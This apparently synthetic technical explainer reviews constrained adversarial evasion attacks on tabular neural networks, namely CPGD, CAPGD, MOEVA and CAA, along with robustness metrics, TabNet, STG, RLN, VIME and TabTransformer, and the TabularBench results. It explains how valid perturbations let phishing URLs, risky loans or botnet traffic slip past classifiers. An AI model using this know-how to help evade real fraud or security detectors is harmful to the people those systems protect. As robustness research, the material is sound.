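# How different tabular neural networks hold up against constrained adversarial attacks

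## What is a constrained attack on a tabular model, and how is robustness scored?

In tabular data, each row is one case, such as a loan application, web address, network connection or patient, and each column (a feature) is a recorded property. A classifier trained on a table sorts new rows into classes, such as "will repay" or "will default". An adversarial attack, or evasion attack, makes small deliberate changes to a row so that the classifier puts it in the wrong class. Researchers first studied these attacks on images, and the work on tables is newer and more scattered. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) found 53 publications that introduce or apply such attacks, spread over credit scoring, fraud, phishing and intrusion detection.

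Most of the evidence on which designs, or architectures, of tabular neural networks withstand attack comes from two papers by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (both 2024). *Constrained Adaptive Attack* introduces a strong attack and tests it against five architectures. *Tabular Bench* uses that attack to score more than 200 models. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the attack is allowed to change a row.

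### Possible and impossible changes

Suppose a classifier detects phishing URLs using measurements such as the URL's length, the length of its hostname (the part that names the server), and the number of slashes. One phishing URL is 54 characters long, with a 22-character hostname. An attack borrowed from image recognition might change its classification to "legitimate" by raising the hostname length to 70, but no such URL can exist, because a hostname cannot be longer than the URL that contains it. If the attack instead raises the URL length to 61 and leaves the hostname length at 22, the phisher can make this change by adding seven characters to the end of the URL.

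Attacks that ignore this distinction often produce invalid rows. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an image attack without constraints gave a categorical feature called State values as high as 247,739. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers, against two tabular networks. PGD made a credit-scoring network misclassify 22.2% of the attacked rows and a botnet detector misclassify all of them, but none of the altered rows were valid. The team then passed PGD's output to a mathematical solver that looks for a valid row nearby. On the botnet data, the solver found a valid row every time, but the network classified all of these rows correctly, so an attack has to account for validity from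 the start of its search.

### The formal definition

Let $x$ be a row of $d$ numbers, $y$ its correct class, and $h_c(x)$ the score that the classifier gives to class $c$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_c h_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad x+\delta \models \Omega .$$

An attack succeeds if the classifier gets the altered row wrong, the size of the change stays within a budget $\epsilon$, and the altered row satisfies $\Omega$, the domain's rules. The last condition makes the attack constrained. Both 2024 papers measure size with the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared feature changes) and set $\epsilon$ to 0.5. If features are scaled from 0 to 1, the attacker can move one feature by half its range, or 25 features by a tenth of their range each.

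Simonetto and colleagues sort the rules into four types. Immutability rules list the features that an attacker cannot touch; in their loan data these are the 19 features that the lender controls. Bounds give each feature a minimum and a maximum. Type rules keep a whole number whole and a category a real category. Relations tie features to one another, as with the two lengths of the URL. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, an earlier version of the 2024 attack paper, give a loan example: an applicant cannot have more open accounts than total accounts. A harder relation fixes the monthly instalment $I$ from the loan amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $R$ and the number of months $T$:

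$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1} .$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about 332. An attacker who cuts the loan to 9,000 must also cut the instalment to about 299 to keep the row consistent.

Immutability, bounds and types mostly concern one feature at a time, so an attack can enforce them by freezing, clipping or rounding. Most earlier tabular attacks don't support relations between features. Of the ten groups of tabular attacks that Simonetto and colleagues compare, only their own two do. The rule language from 2021 covers any comparison between arithmetic expressions, and comparisons can be joined by "and" or "or". A rule may also refer to a feature's original value, as in "the number of connections may not fall". Someone has to write these rules, whereas CaFA, a rival attack that *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes,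 mines its relations from the data.

In the standard setting, the attacker has the model's parameters, the feature list and $\Omega$, which is the worst case for the defender. Simonetto and colleagues set out ten scenarios in 2023. In the weakest, the attacker has no access to the model or the domain rules, and has only data that resembles the training set.

The definition also assumes that the altered row still belongs to class $y$. This is usually safe for images, since a cat with slightly different pixels is still a cat, but less so for tables. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one feature but describes a different applicant, whom a lender might rightly treat differently. A change that favours the attacker can also alter the true class, since a borrower who asks for a smaller loan may actually be a better risk. The scoring counts every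 such row as a model error, so some of the measured vulnerability may be reasonable responses to a changed case.

### Four attacks

PGD is the starting point. Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct class. PGD holds the weights still and adjusts the row to raise the loss. One step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x\, l(h(x^{(k)}),y)\big),$$

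where the gradient $\nabla_x l$ gives the direction in which the loss rises for each feature, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ pulls the row back if it has strayed further than $\epsilon$ from the original.

Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), from the 2021 paper, keeps this loop and changes the quantity that it climbs:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = l(h(x),y) - \sum_{\omega_i\in\Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x,\omega_i) .$$

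Each penalty measures how badly the row breaks one rule, and is zero when the row obeys the rule. For a rule of the form $a \le b$ the penalty is $\max(0, a-b)$, so the impossible URL above, with a hostname of 70 in an address of 54, has a penalty of 16 before scaling. For $a = b$ it is $|a-b|$. With 1,000 iterations, CPGD flipped only 9.85% of the loan rows and none of the botnet rows. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the botnet result to the dataset's 360 constraints, whose gradients point in different and sometimes opposite directions. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) replaces the plain sum of penalties with augmented Lagrange multipliers, which allow finer control over how strictly each rule applies.

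A second weakness is that CPGD shrinks its step size on a fixed schedule, whether or not the attack is making progress. With the ten iterations that the 2024 attack paper allows, the printed formula divides the step size by ten at each iteration (this reference's arithmetic), so nearly all the movement happens in the first step.

CAPGD, the 2024 successor, fixes this. It starts with a step of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step was not halved then. It also adds momentum, combining three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move. It runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget, in case every way of raising the loss from the original row leads to invalid rows. After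 every iteration, a repair operator recomputes any feature that a rule defines by an equation, such as the loan instalment. CPGD already had a repair function in 2021 for rules that gradients could not handle, so this part is less new than the 2024 paper suggests. When Simonetto and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, removing the adaptive step usually weakened the attack most. Without it, one network's robust accuracy on hospital data rose from 10.2% to 42.3%. Removing the repair made a clear difference only on the loan data.

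MOEVA, also from the 2021 paper, is a genetic algorithm. Its first candidates are copies of the original row, which satisfies every constraint. In each generation it mixes the features of pairs of candidates, then randomly changes some of the features that an attacker may alter, within their bounds. It scores each candidate on the model's probability for the correct class, the distance from the original, and the total constraint penalty, with lower being better for all three. A candidate survives if no other candidate is better on one score and at least as good on the rest. The algorithm fills any remaining places with candidates that keep the population varied. Since MOEVA needs only the model's output probabilities, it also works on random forests, which have no gradients.

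MOEVA is much slower than CAPGD. In the 2024 settings, it produces 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations, or 10,000 per attacked row. Across the attack paper's networks and datasets, MOEVA took 48 to 165 seconds per run, while CAPGD took 1 to 9 seconds.

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the rows that CAPGD failed to flip. CAPGD goes first because it takes less computation. Each attack also flips rows that the other misses. In a comparison of three attacks, Simonetto and colleagues counted 477 rows that only CAPGD could flip and 953 that only MOEVA could. The 2023 version of CAA also included CPGD, but the 2024 version leaves it out because CAPGD flipped every row that CPGD did. CAA ran up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, though it was slightly slower on the botnet data, where CAPGD flipped no rows.

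A row survives CAA only if both attacks fail on it, so in a results table the CAA figure should be at or below the lower of the two attacks' separate figures, apart from random variation. Surviving doesn't prove that a row is safe, because a longer attack might succeed. In 2021, MOEVA flipped 12.92% of the botnet rows after 100 generations and 99.48% after 500. The 2024 papers use 100 generations by default on every dataset, including the botnet one, so a high score on it may mean that the network is robust or that the attack stopped early.

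CAA has nonetheless become the usual point of comparison. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses CAPGD and CAA on newer pretrained networks. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a simplified attack inspired by CAPGD and leaves a comparison with full CAPGD to future work. *FraudBench* (2026) agrees that adversarial financial records must be valid, so a row with a negative transaction amount doesn't count, but it criticizes TabularBench for omitting concerns specific to fraud, such as the tree-based models that firms use in production.

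### How the scores work

Both 2024 papers attack only one class per dataset, the critical class, which contains the rows an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing URLs, botnet traffic, or loans that the lender should reject. Clean recall is the share of critical-class rows that the model classifies correctly before any attack. TabularBench labels it "ID" accuracy, for in-distribution. Robust accuracy is the share of critical-class rows that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The attack skips rows that the model already misclassifies, and these count as errors in both figures. If the attack returns an invalid row, Simonetto and colleagues revert it to the original and count the attack as a failure.

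If a model catches 90 of 100 phishing URLs, its clean recall is 90%. The attack then targets those 90. For 54, it finds a valid row that the model calls legitimate. For another 9, it fools the model only with impossible rows, and for the last 27 it finds nothing. The 9 count as failed attacks, so the model still catches 36 of the 100 and its robust accuracy is 36%.

A second model might catch only 60 of the 100 and lose 24 of those to the attack. Its robust accuracy is also 36%, but it resisted the attack better and was worse at spotting phishing before the attack. This reference separates the two effects with its own measure, the survival ratio, which is robust accuracy divided by clean recall. The first model's survival ratio is 36/90, or 40%, and the second's is 36/60, or 60%. Many attack papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that fool the model. Dyrmishi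 and colleagues note that robust accuracy equals one minus the success rate only when the attack starts solely from correctly classified rows. The survival ratio counts only those rows, so it equals one minus the success rate on them.

All three figures ignore the other class. A model that labels every URL as phishing would score 100% on each of them.

### Adversarial training

Standard training chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average loss on unaltered rows as small as possible. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst allowed change to each row:

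$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} l\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make to $x$. Finding the true worst case for every row would take far too long, so in practice an attack supplies an approximation during training; in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues use PGD for this and then test the result with the much stronger CAA.

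## How do the architectures differ, and why might that affect robustness?

An architecture determines how a model computes a score for each class from a row's features. A gradient attack traces that computation backward from the score to the features, so a design that excludes some features or passes them through extra layers changes what the attack can find. The predictions below are hypotheses based on the designs. These architectures were designed to improve accuracy on tables, and the papers that introduced them are not evidence about robustness to attacks.

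### The multilayer perceptron as baseline

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes a row through layers of weighted sums. With one hidden layer, its scores are

$$h(x) = W_2\,\max(0,\;W_1x+b_1)+b_2 .$$

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of all the features, using a row of $W_1$ as the weights, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. $W_2$ then combines the units' outputs into class scores. Changing any one feature can therefore usually move the scores a little.

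A network classifies a row correctly as long as the correct class has the highest score. Let the gap be the correct class's score minus the other class's score, and let $g$ be the gradient of the gap with respect to the features. A small change $\delta$ to the features shifts the gap by about $g\cdot\delta$, so within an $L_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ the largest possible shift is about $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. A network is therefore more robust to small changes when its gaps are large or its gradients are small.

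Using fewer features doesn't necessarily shorten a network's gradient. Suppose one network depends on 100 features with a slope of 0.1 each, and another on 4 features with a slope of 0.5 each. Both gradients have length 1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift either network's gap by 0.5, moving each of the 100 features by 0.05 or each of the 4 by 0.25. But if domain rules freeze four features, the first network is barely affected, while the second could be completely protected.

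The MLP is a strong baseline. *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets* (2021) reports that on 40 datasets, MLPs with carefully chosen regularization (training methods that discourage overfitting) were more accurate than specialized tabular networks and boosted decision trees. *TabTransformer* (Huang, Khetan and colleagues, 2020) compares models on 15 datasets by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks one class above the other. A plain MLP averaged 81.8%, and TabNet averaged 77.1%. TabularBench's five architectures don't include a plain MLP, which makes it harder to tell what the specialized designs add.

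### Insensitivity and gradient masking

A gradient attack can fail because the network is insensitive, meaning that no allowed change to the row would flip the prediction. It can also fail because of gradient masking, where such a change exists but the gradient is zero or points in another direction.

Masking can easily arise by accident. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a logit lead of 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. Multiplying all the weights and biases in the last layer by ten raises the lead to 50, but every row keeps its class and an attacker needs the same changes to flip it. The probability now differs from 1 by only about $2\times10^{-22}$, which 32-bit precision rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss then becomes zero too, so a gradient-based attack stops changing the row and the network looks more robust than it is.

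A decision tree's output stays constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, yet a tiny step across a threshold can change the class. A network that closely imitates a tree will have some of the same flat regions and sudden jumps.

### Sparse networks: RLN and STG

A Regularization Learning Network (RLN) is an MLP with an unusual training procedure. Ordinary regularization adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, with one coefficient for the whole network. Shavitt and Segal (2018), in *Regularization Learning Networks*, gave each weight $w_i$ a coefficient $\lambda_i$ of its own:

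$$\mathcal{L}^{\dagger} = \mathcal{L} + \sum_i e^{\lambda_i}\,\|w_i\| .$$

They reasoned that features in a table differ far more in importance than pixels in an image. A patient's age can transform a forecast of life expectancy, while the time since the last test may hardly matter. Since a large network would need millions of coefficients, RLN learns them during training with the rule

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \nu\,\eta\,g_i\,r_i ,$$

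where $r_i$ is the gradient of the penalty on the weight, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on the next batch of rows, and $\nu$ and $\eta$ are learning rates. If $g_i$ and $r_i$ have the same sign, the penalty moved the weight in a direction that also lowers the loss, and the coefficient rises. If the signs differ, the coefficient falls. RLN then shifts all the coefficients to keep their average constant, so a lighter penalty on one weight means heavier penalties elsewhere.

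On data about the gut bacteria of 2,574 people, this procedure set 99.8% of the weights to zero and cut off 82% of the input features (a figure caption in the same paper implies 88%). The surviving weights were about as large as those of an ordinary network. By the twentieth pass through the data, the average coefficient on the first layer's surviving weights had fallen from −6.6 to −9.4, making their penalty about 16 times weaker (this reference's arithmetic).

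So RLN resembles the network with 4 steep slopes more than the one with 100 shallow ones. The hypothesis is that its sparsity gives no general protection, and that its robustness depends on whether the attacker can alter the few features it still uses. Simonetto and colleagues describe RLN's coefficients as a way to reduce sensitivity, but Shavitt and Segal measured how much predictions for the same rows varied between trained models, not how much they changed when a row was altered. Predictions from their ten best RLN models had an average variance of 1.3%, against 14% for ordinary networks. There is also no particular reason to expect masking in RLN, because at prediction time it is an MLP with most of its connections missing.

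STG, short for stochastic gates, removes features more directly. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) puts a gate in front of each feature and multiplies the feature by the gate's value. During training the gate for feature $d$ is

$$z_d = \max\big(0,\;\min(1,\;\mu_d+\xi_d)\big), \qquad \xi_d\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\mu_d$ is a learned number and $\xi_d$ is random noise. The loss includes a penalty on the expected number of open gates:

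$$\lambda\sum_d \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_d}{\sigma}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so each term is the probability that a gate is above zero. Every $\mu_d$ starts at 0.5. If $\sigma$ is also 0.5, each gate starts with an 84% chance of being open, which drops to about 2% if $\mu_d$ falls to −1. The penalty pushes every gate towards closing, and the prediction loss counteracts it only for features that improve the predictions.

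After training, STG drops the noise and fixes each gate at $\hat z_d=\max(0,\min(1,\mu_d))$. *GRAFT* (2026), which uses the same gates to predict survival times, explains that all rows in a batch share one set of gates, so each gate reflects a feature's importance across the population, not for one patient. Fixing the gates also avoids another source of masking, because noise at prediction time would give an attacker a different gradient at every query.

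The effect of a closed gate follows from the chain rule. Write the network as $h(x)=f(u)$, where $u_d=\hat z_d x_d$. Then

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_d} = \hat z_d\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_d} .$$

If $\hat z_d=0$, then $u_d$ is zero whatever value $x_d$ takes, so feature $d$ has no influence on the prediction and its gradient is zero. Because the zero gradient is accurate, this is not gradient masking, and a genetic search such as MOEVA would do no better with that feature.

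The guarantee covers only fully closed gates. A gate at 0.3 cuts the feature to 30% of its size, but the next layer can undo this with weights 3.3 times as large. On synthetic datasets the gates settled at 0 or 1. On data with a weak signal, the paper recommends stopping training early and applying a cutoff such as 0.5, since waiting for the gates to settle may cause overfitting.

A closed gate can also help a constrained attacker. Suppose a phishing detector treats long URLs as suspicious and long hostnames as a good sign. An attacker who lengthens the hostname may have to lengthen the URL too, which makes the site look more suspicious. If STG closes the gate on URL length, the longer URL no longer counts against the attacker, though it still uses up part of the distance budget. The hypothesis is therefore that STG should resist attacks when its closed gates cover features the attacker would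 otherwise exploit, but it may lose some clean recall by ignoring those features.

### TabNet's masks change with the row

TabNet also selects features, but separately for each row. In the design of Arık and Pfister (2019), in *TabNet*, the network works through a row in several steps, and each step applies a mask $M_i$ to the features:

$$M_i=\mathrm{sparsemax}\big(P_{i-1}\cdot q_i(a_{i-1})\big),\qquad [d_i,\,a_i]=f_i(M_i\cdot x),\qquad P_i=\prod_{j\le i}(\gamma-M_j).$$

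A small layer $q_i$ scores every feature using $a_{i-1}$, the information passed from the previous step. The factor $P_{i-1}$ lowers the scores of features that earlier steps have used. If $\gamma=1$, a feature that one step has used fully cannot appear in another. The masked row then goes through $f_i$, which produces a contribution $d_i$ to the decision and the information $a_i$ for the next step. TabNet sets negative contributions to zero, adds the results across steps and applies a final linear layer.

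Sparsemax converts scores into weights that add up to 1, as the more common softmax does, but it sets low weights to exactly zero. For three features with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, sparsemax gives weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while softmax gives about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18.

Arık and Pfister note that a feature with a mask of zero should contribute nothing to the decision. Such a feature resembles one behind a closed STG gate, but only while the mask stays the same. TabNet computes its masks from the row, so an attacker who changes one feature can alter the mask and bring in another feature. In the example, the third feature enters once its score passes 0.4. Below that, a small increase in its score leaves all three weights unchanged, so an attacker can't tell from the gradient that a larger increase would bring the feature in.

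This suggests that TabNet will be more fragile than its sparse masks would lead you to expect, and that gradient attacks may miss some of that fragility. TabNet is also designed to imitate decision trees, with boundaries that sharpen as certain coefficients grow, and sharp boundaries create the flat regions and jumps described above. A search attack that tries larger moves doesn't need a gradient to cross them.

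### TabTransformer and the continuous features

TabTransformer treats categories and numbers differently. It looks up each categorical feature, such as a job or a marital status, in a table that stores a list of numbers (an embedding) for every category. The embeddings then pass through Transformer layers, which use self-attention to mix information between them:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(K,Q,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{k}}\right)V .$$

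$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned transformations of the embeddings, and $k$ is the length of one key vector. The softmax gives each feature a set of weights over all the categorical features, and the feature's new embedding is the weighted average of their value vectors (the rows of $V$). After six such layers, the embedding for a job also reflects the person's education and marital status.

Continuous features skip all of this. TabTransformer joins them to the finished embeddings $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and feeds everything to a final MLP, $g$:

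$$h(x)=g\big(c_1,\dots,c_m,\;x_{\mathrm{cont}}\big).$$

With no categorical features, $h(x)=g(x_{\mathrm{cont}})$, which is an MLP. With a few categorical features, the gradient for a continuous feature still passes only through $g$, and the categories affect only which hidden units are active. Even on tables with categories, the attention layers improved accuracy only modestly. When Huang and colleagues removed them, which they say leaves an MLP, the average AUC fell by 1.0 percentage point, and the full model scored higher on 14 of the 15 datasets.

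TabTransformer should therefore be about as robust as an MLP of similar size on mostly continuous data. The botnet table should be a good test of this, because its features mostly describe packets, bytes and connection times. The prediction is less clear for the phishing table, which mixes lengths and counts with yes/no flags, because it depends on whether the code treats the flags as categories.

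The attack budget may make the attention layers matter even less. Simonetto and colleagues store each category in the loan data as its own 0/1 column. Switching a category changes two columns by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41), which exceeds the budget of 0.5. If the attack measures distance on these columns at full scale, it cannot switch a category, and the attention layers receive the same input before and after the attack.

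Huang and colleagues claim that TabTransformer is robust. They replaced a growing share of the categorical values in test rows with random values from the same column, and TabTransformer's AUC fell less than the MLP's on the three datasets shown. They conjecture that attention lets the model correct a noisy feature using the features around it. But an attacker looks for the most damaging change, not a random one, and the test did not change the continuous features. Attention could even help an attacker, because changing one categorical value alters the embeddings of all the others. *A Survey on Deep Tabular Learning* (2024) also describes TabNet, TabTransformer and SAINT as robust, but tolerance of noise is weak evidence of how any of them would perform under attack.

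FT-Transformer, which Gorishniy and colleagues introduced in 2021, embeds continuous features as well as categorical ones and passes them all through attention, so the argument that TabTransformer reduces to an MLP on continuous data doesn't apply to it. Its gradients for continuous features pass through all the attention layers, but it isn't clear from the design alone whether that makes them larger or smaller.

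### VIME learns to repair damaged rows

VIME differs from an MLP mainly in how it learns. In 2020, Yoon, Zhang and colleagues, in *VIME*, set out to use rows that have no class labels. Their method first damages a row $x$:

$$\tilde x = m\odot\bar x+(1-m)\odot x .$$

The mask $m$ is a random list of zeros and ones, and each value in $\bar x$ is drawn from the same column of another row. Suppose a URL has a length of 54, a hostname length of 22 and three slashes. If the mask selects the second feature and the random draw is 31, the damaged row is (54, 31, 3). An encoder $e$ converts the damaged row into an internal representation, which two small networks use to predict which features changed and what their original values were. For these predictions to be accurate, the encoder has to learn how the columns depend on one another.

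The second stage trains a predictor $f$ on top of the encoder. Besides the usual loss on labelled rows, it uses a consistency loss that penalizes the model when damage to a row changes its output:

$$\mathcal{L}_u=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(e(\tilde x))-f(e(x)))^2\big].$$

Simonetto and colleagues tuned the weight on this loss and the number of damaged copies per row, so their VIME models presumably include it. To classify a new row, VIME computes $f(e(x))$ without any masks. In the reproduction that *TransTab* (2022) used for comparison, the encoder was a single layer as wide as the input, followed by a classifier with three layers of 100 units. This network is close to an ordinary MLP, and its gradients should be as usable as an MLP's.

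The consistency loss resembles adversarial training, but it uses random corruption instead of worst-case changes. It should discourage VIME from relying on any single feature, because a random swap could remove that feature at any time. That helps against an attacker who makes one large change. It may do little against an attacker who shifts 25 features by a tenth of their range, all in a harmful direction, since random swaps rarely produce that combination. Some of the corrupted rows are also impossible, so VIME trains partly on rows that a constrained attacker could never submit. For example, swapping a hostname length of 60 into the row for the 54-character URL breaks the rule that a hostname can't be longer than its URL. The hypothesis is that VIME will be modestly more robust than a plain MLP, but that the gain will be smaller than adversarial training could give.

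### SAINT and the other rows in the batch

SAINT (Somepalli et al., 2021) applies attention in two directions, which *MultiTab* (2025) describes as column-wise and row-wise. Column-wise attention mixes information between the features of one row. Row-wise attention mixes information between the rows of a batch, the group of rows that the network processes together. *XTab* (2023) explains that, for row-wise attention, SAINT joins all the feature embeddings of each row into one long embedding, and the rows exchange information through these long embeddings.

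Attention across rows breaks an assumption behind the formal definition of an attack, which treats the score $h(x)$ as a function of one row. In SAINT the score for row $i$ is

$$h_i = h(x_i;\;x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},x_{i+1},\dots,x_n),$$

so the same URL may count as phishing in one batch and as legitimate in another. An attack that alters many rows at once changes the context of each row along with the row itself. A row that flips among other altered rows might not flip among ordinary ones.

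MOEVA has a different version of this problem, because all 100 candidates in a generation descend from the same original row. If the code sends them to SAINT as one batch, each candidate's score depends on 99 near-copies of itself, unlike the traffic a deployed model would receive.

An evaluator can avoid both problems by fixing a set of ordinary rows as context, altering one row at a time and repeating the test with several contexts. But row-wise attention could also let an attacker who can submit several rows leave the phishing URL unchanged and choose its neighbours so that SAINT misclassifies it. A distance budget on the phishing row would not limit this attack. SAINT's robustness may therefore depend as much on who chooses the other rows in the batch as on its weights. TabularBench doesn't include SAINT.

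### Looking for masking in the attack results

One check for gradient masking is to compare a gradient attack with a search that needs no gradients. If the search changes the model's predictions on many rows where the gradient attack fails, the gradients may be misleading. Simonetto and colleagues ran a gradient attack (CAPGD) and a search (MOEVA) separately on five networks after standard training. The table shows robust accuracy under MOEVA minus robust accuracy under CAPGD, in percentage points, calculated here from their 2024 figures. A negative number means that MOEVA lowered accuracy more.

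| Network | Phishing | Loans | Botnet | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | +7.3 | −16.4 | 0.0 | +11.2 |
| RLN | +11.0 | +0.6 | −3.8 | +5.9 |
| VIME | +0.2 | +21.5 | −54.3 | +8.0 |
| STG | −14.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +3.7 |
| TabNet | −1.8 | −5.5 | −96.1 | +3.7 |

The largest gaps are on the botnet data, where MOEVA flipped every row that TabNet had classified correctly. The 360 domain rules are a more likely cause than masking by TabNet, because CAPGD failed on all five networks there. The botnet detector that unconstrained PGD fooled in 2021 had informative gradients until the rules were applied. A small gap on this dataset doesn't show insensitivity either. RLN's robust accuracy was 94.0% after MOEVA's usual 100 generations, but it fell below 40% after 200 and to zero after 1,000.

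On every dataset except the botnet data, CAPGD matched or beat MOEVA against both RLN and VIME, as predicted, so the gradients of both networks were usable. Against TabNet, MOEVA did slightly better than CAPGD on the phishing and loan data, which suggests gradient masking, but CAPGD did better on the hospital data. These results only weakly support the hypothesis about TabNet's masks.

The −16.4 for TabTransformer on the loan data is harder to explain. The loan rules can't be the whole cause, because CAPGD flipped almost all of RLN's predictions under the same rules. An embedding lookup has no useful gradient with respect to the category's code number, so a gradient attack could miss harmful category switches. This explanation works only if the budget allows such switches.

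On the loan data, STG's robust accuracy was 55.5% under one attack and 55.4% under the other. Real insensitivity would produce such similar figures, but two attacks can also fail together. On the phishing data, MOEVA did much more damage than CAPGD. Closed gates can't cause that gap, since they stop both attacks equally, so it must come from the features that STG still uses or from how CAPGD handles the rules. The closed-gate hypothesis is easy to check without running an attack, because Simonetto and colleagues have released their trained models and a gate is closed wherever the learned $\mu_d$ is zero or below.

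## What did TabularBench measure, and what does its score reward?

The attack results so far cover one trained version of each network. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy) extends the comparison to 270 models by varying the architecture, the training method and the synthetic data added to the training set. It ranks the models by robust accuracy, but a nearly useless classifier can come first on that measure alone.

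### The datasets

Simonetto and colleagues looked for public datasets with real data, two classes, clearly defined features and known relations between the features. They found five after what they call an extensive review.

| Dataset (label) | Rows | Features | Relations | Class balance (%) | Critical class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (URL) | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50 / 50 | Phishing URLs |
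| Loans (LCLD) | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 80 / 20 | Loans to reject |
| Botnet (CTU) | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 99.3 / 0.7 | Botnet traffic |
| Hospital (WIDS) | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 91.4 / 8.6 | Patients who die |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 45.5 / 54.5 | Malicious programs |

The phishing data has the simplest rules. Seven are linear, like the limit on hostname length, and seven have the form "if $a>0$ then $b>0$". For example, a URL that contains "http" must also contain a slash.

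According to the appendix, every row in the loan data is a loan that the company Lending Club approved, and the label records whether the borrower repaid it. "Reject" therefore means that the lender should have refused the loan, although the main text describes the data as a mix of accepted and rejected applications. The data excludes the applicants whom Lending Club turned down, who may be quite different from those it approved.

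Only 407 of the roughly 55,000 rows in the test set are botnet traffic, so one row moves a score on this dataset by about a quarter of a percentage point. Simonetto and colleagues don't report the 407, but it follows from a recall of 0.982801 on their leaderboard, which is 400/407.

The hospital data covers patients in intensive care. No one has an obvious reason to make a dying patient look likely to survive, so this dataset is more a test of the method than a security scenario.

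The malware data hardly tests the networks. After standard training, the five networks scored between 93% and 99% before the attack and between 93% and 97% after it. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the malware models are completely robust and leave them out of the experiments with synthetic data. The attack was also very slow on this data, taking more than an hour on TabNet, while the slowest run on any other dataset took about three minutes.

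The attack budget may also explain these high scores. The malware features include the libraries and system functions that a program imports. If each import is a yes/no column, adding even one exceeds the distance budget. Switching a category in the loan data may exceed it too. The other datasets also have yes/no features, but the malware data probably has far more of them. All the malware scores are whole percentages, which suggests either rounding or a sample of about 100 rows.

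### Models, training and attack

The five architectures are TabTransformer, RLN, VIME, STG and TabNet. SAINT and the plain multilayer perceptron are missing from the published comparison, although the software library supports the perceptron.

Before any attack, the networks perform about as well as XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The table gives their AUC after standard training.

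| Model | Phishing | Loans | Botnet | Hospital | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 0.984 | 0.719 | 0.991 | 0.869 | 0.993 |
| STG | 0.973 | 0.709 | 0.988 | 0.866 | 0.991 |
| TabNet | 0.986 | 0.722 | 0.996 | 0.870 | 0.994 |
| TabTransformer | 0.981 | 0.717 | 0.979 | 0.874 | 0.994 |
| VIME | 0.974 | 0.714 | 0.987 | 0.865 | 0.989 |
| XGBoost | 0.993 | 0.723 | 0.994 | 0.887 | 0.997 |

No network trails XGBoost by more than 0.022, and TabNet beats it on the botnet data. Large differences in robustness between these networks therefore can't come from large differences in performance on clean data. XGBoost appears only in this comparison because Simonetto and colleagues did not attack it.

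The team trained each architecture with both standard and adversarial training. For each scheme, they trained one model on real rows alone and others with data augmentation. Five of the six augmentation methods are generative models (WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE). The sixth, Cutmix, combines the features of two real rows from the same class. When using augmentation, they paired each batch of real rows with an equally large batch of synthetic ones. All testing used real rows.

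Two training schemes and seven data options give 14 models per architecture, or 70 per dataset. The botnet results omit GOGGLE, so the detailed tables cover 60 models for that dataset and 270 across all four.

TabularBench uses the CAA attack with the same budget and iteration counts as in the 2024 attack paper. Simonetto and colleagues timed it on 1,000 examples, and they report averages over five random seeds. Clean recall has a standard deviation of zero for every model, which suggests that the seeds repeat the attack on the same trained network. If so, the reported spread reflects random variation in the attack but not in training.

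The benchmark also reports a second robustness score, labelled ADV, for an attack that ignores the domain rules. This attack usually does much less damage than CAA, which follows them. With standard training on phishing URLs, RLN's robust accuracy is 90.1% against the attack without rules and 10.8% against CAA. Impossible rows count as failed attacks, so a high ADV score shows only that an attacker who ignores the rules would fail.

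### False alarms don't count

TabularBench measures robust accuracy only on the critical class. Simonetto and colleagues argue that because they attack a single class, robust accuracy is "the only relevant metric". This fits the attacker's goal, since a phisher wants a phishing URL to pass as legitimate and has no use for the opposite error. But a phishing filter also has to let legitimate URLs through, and it can wrongly block them even when no one is attacking it.

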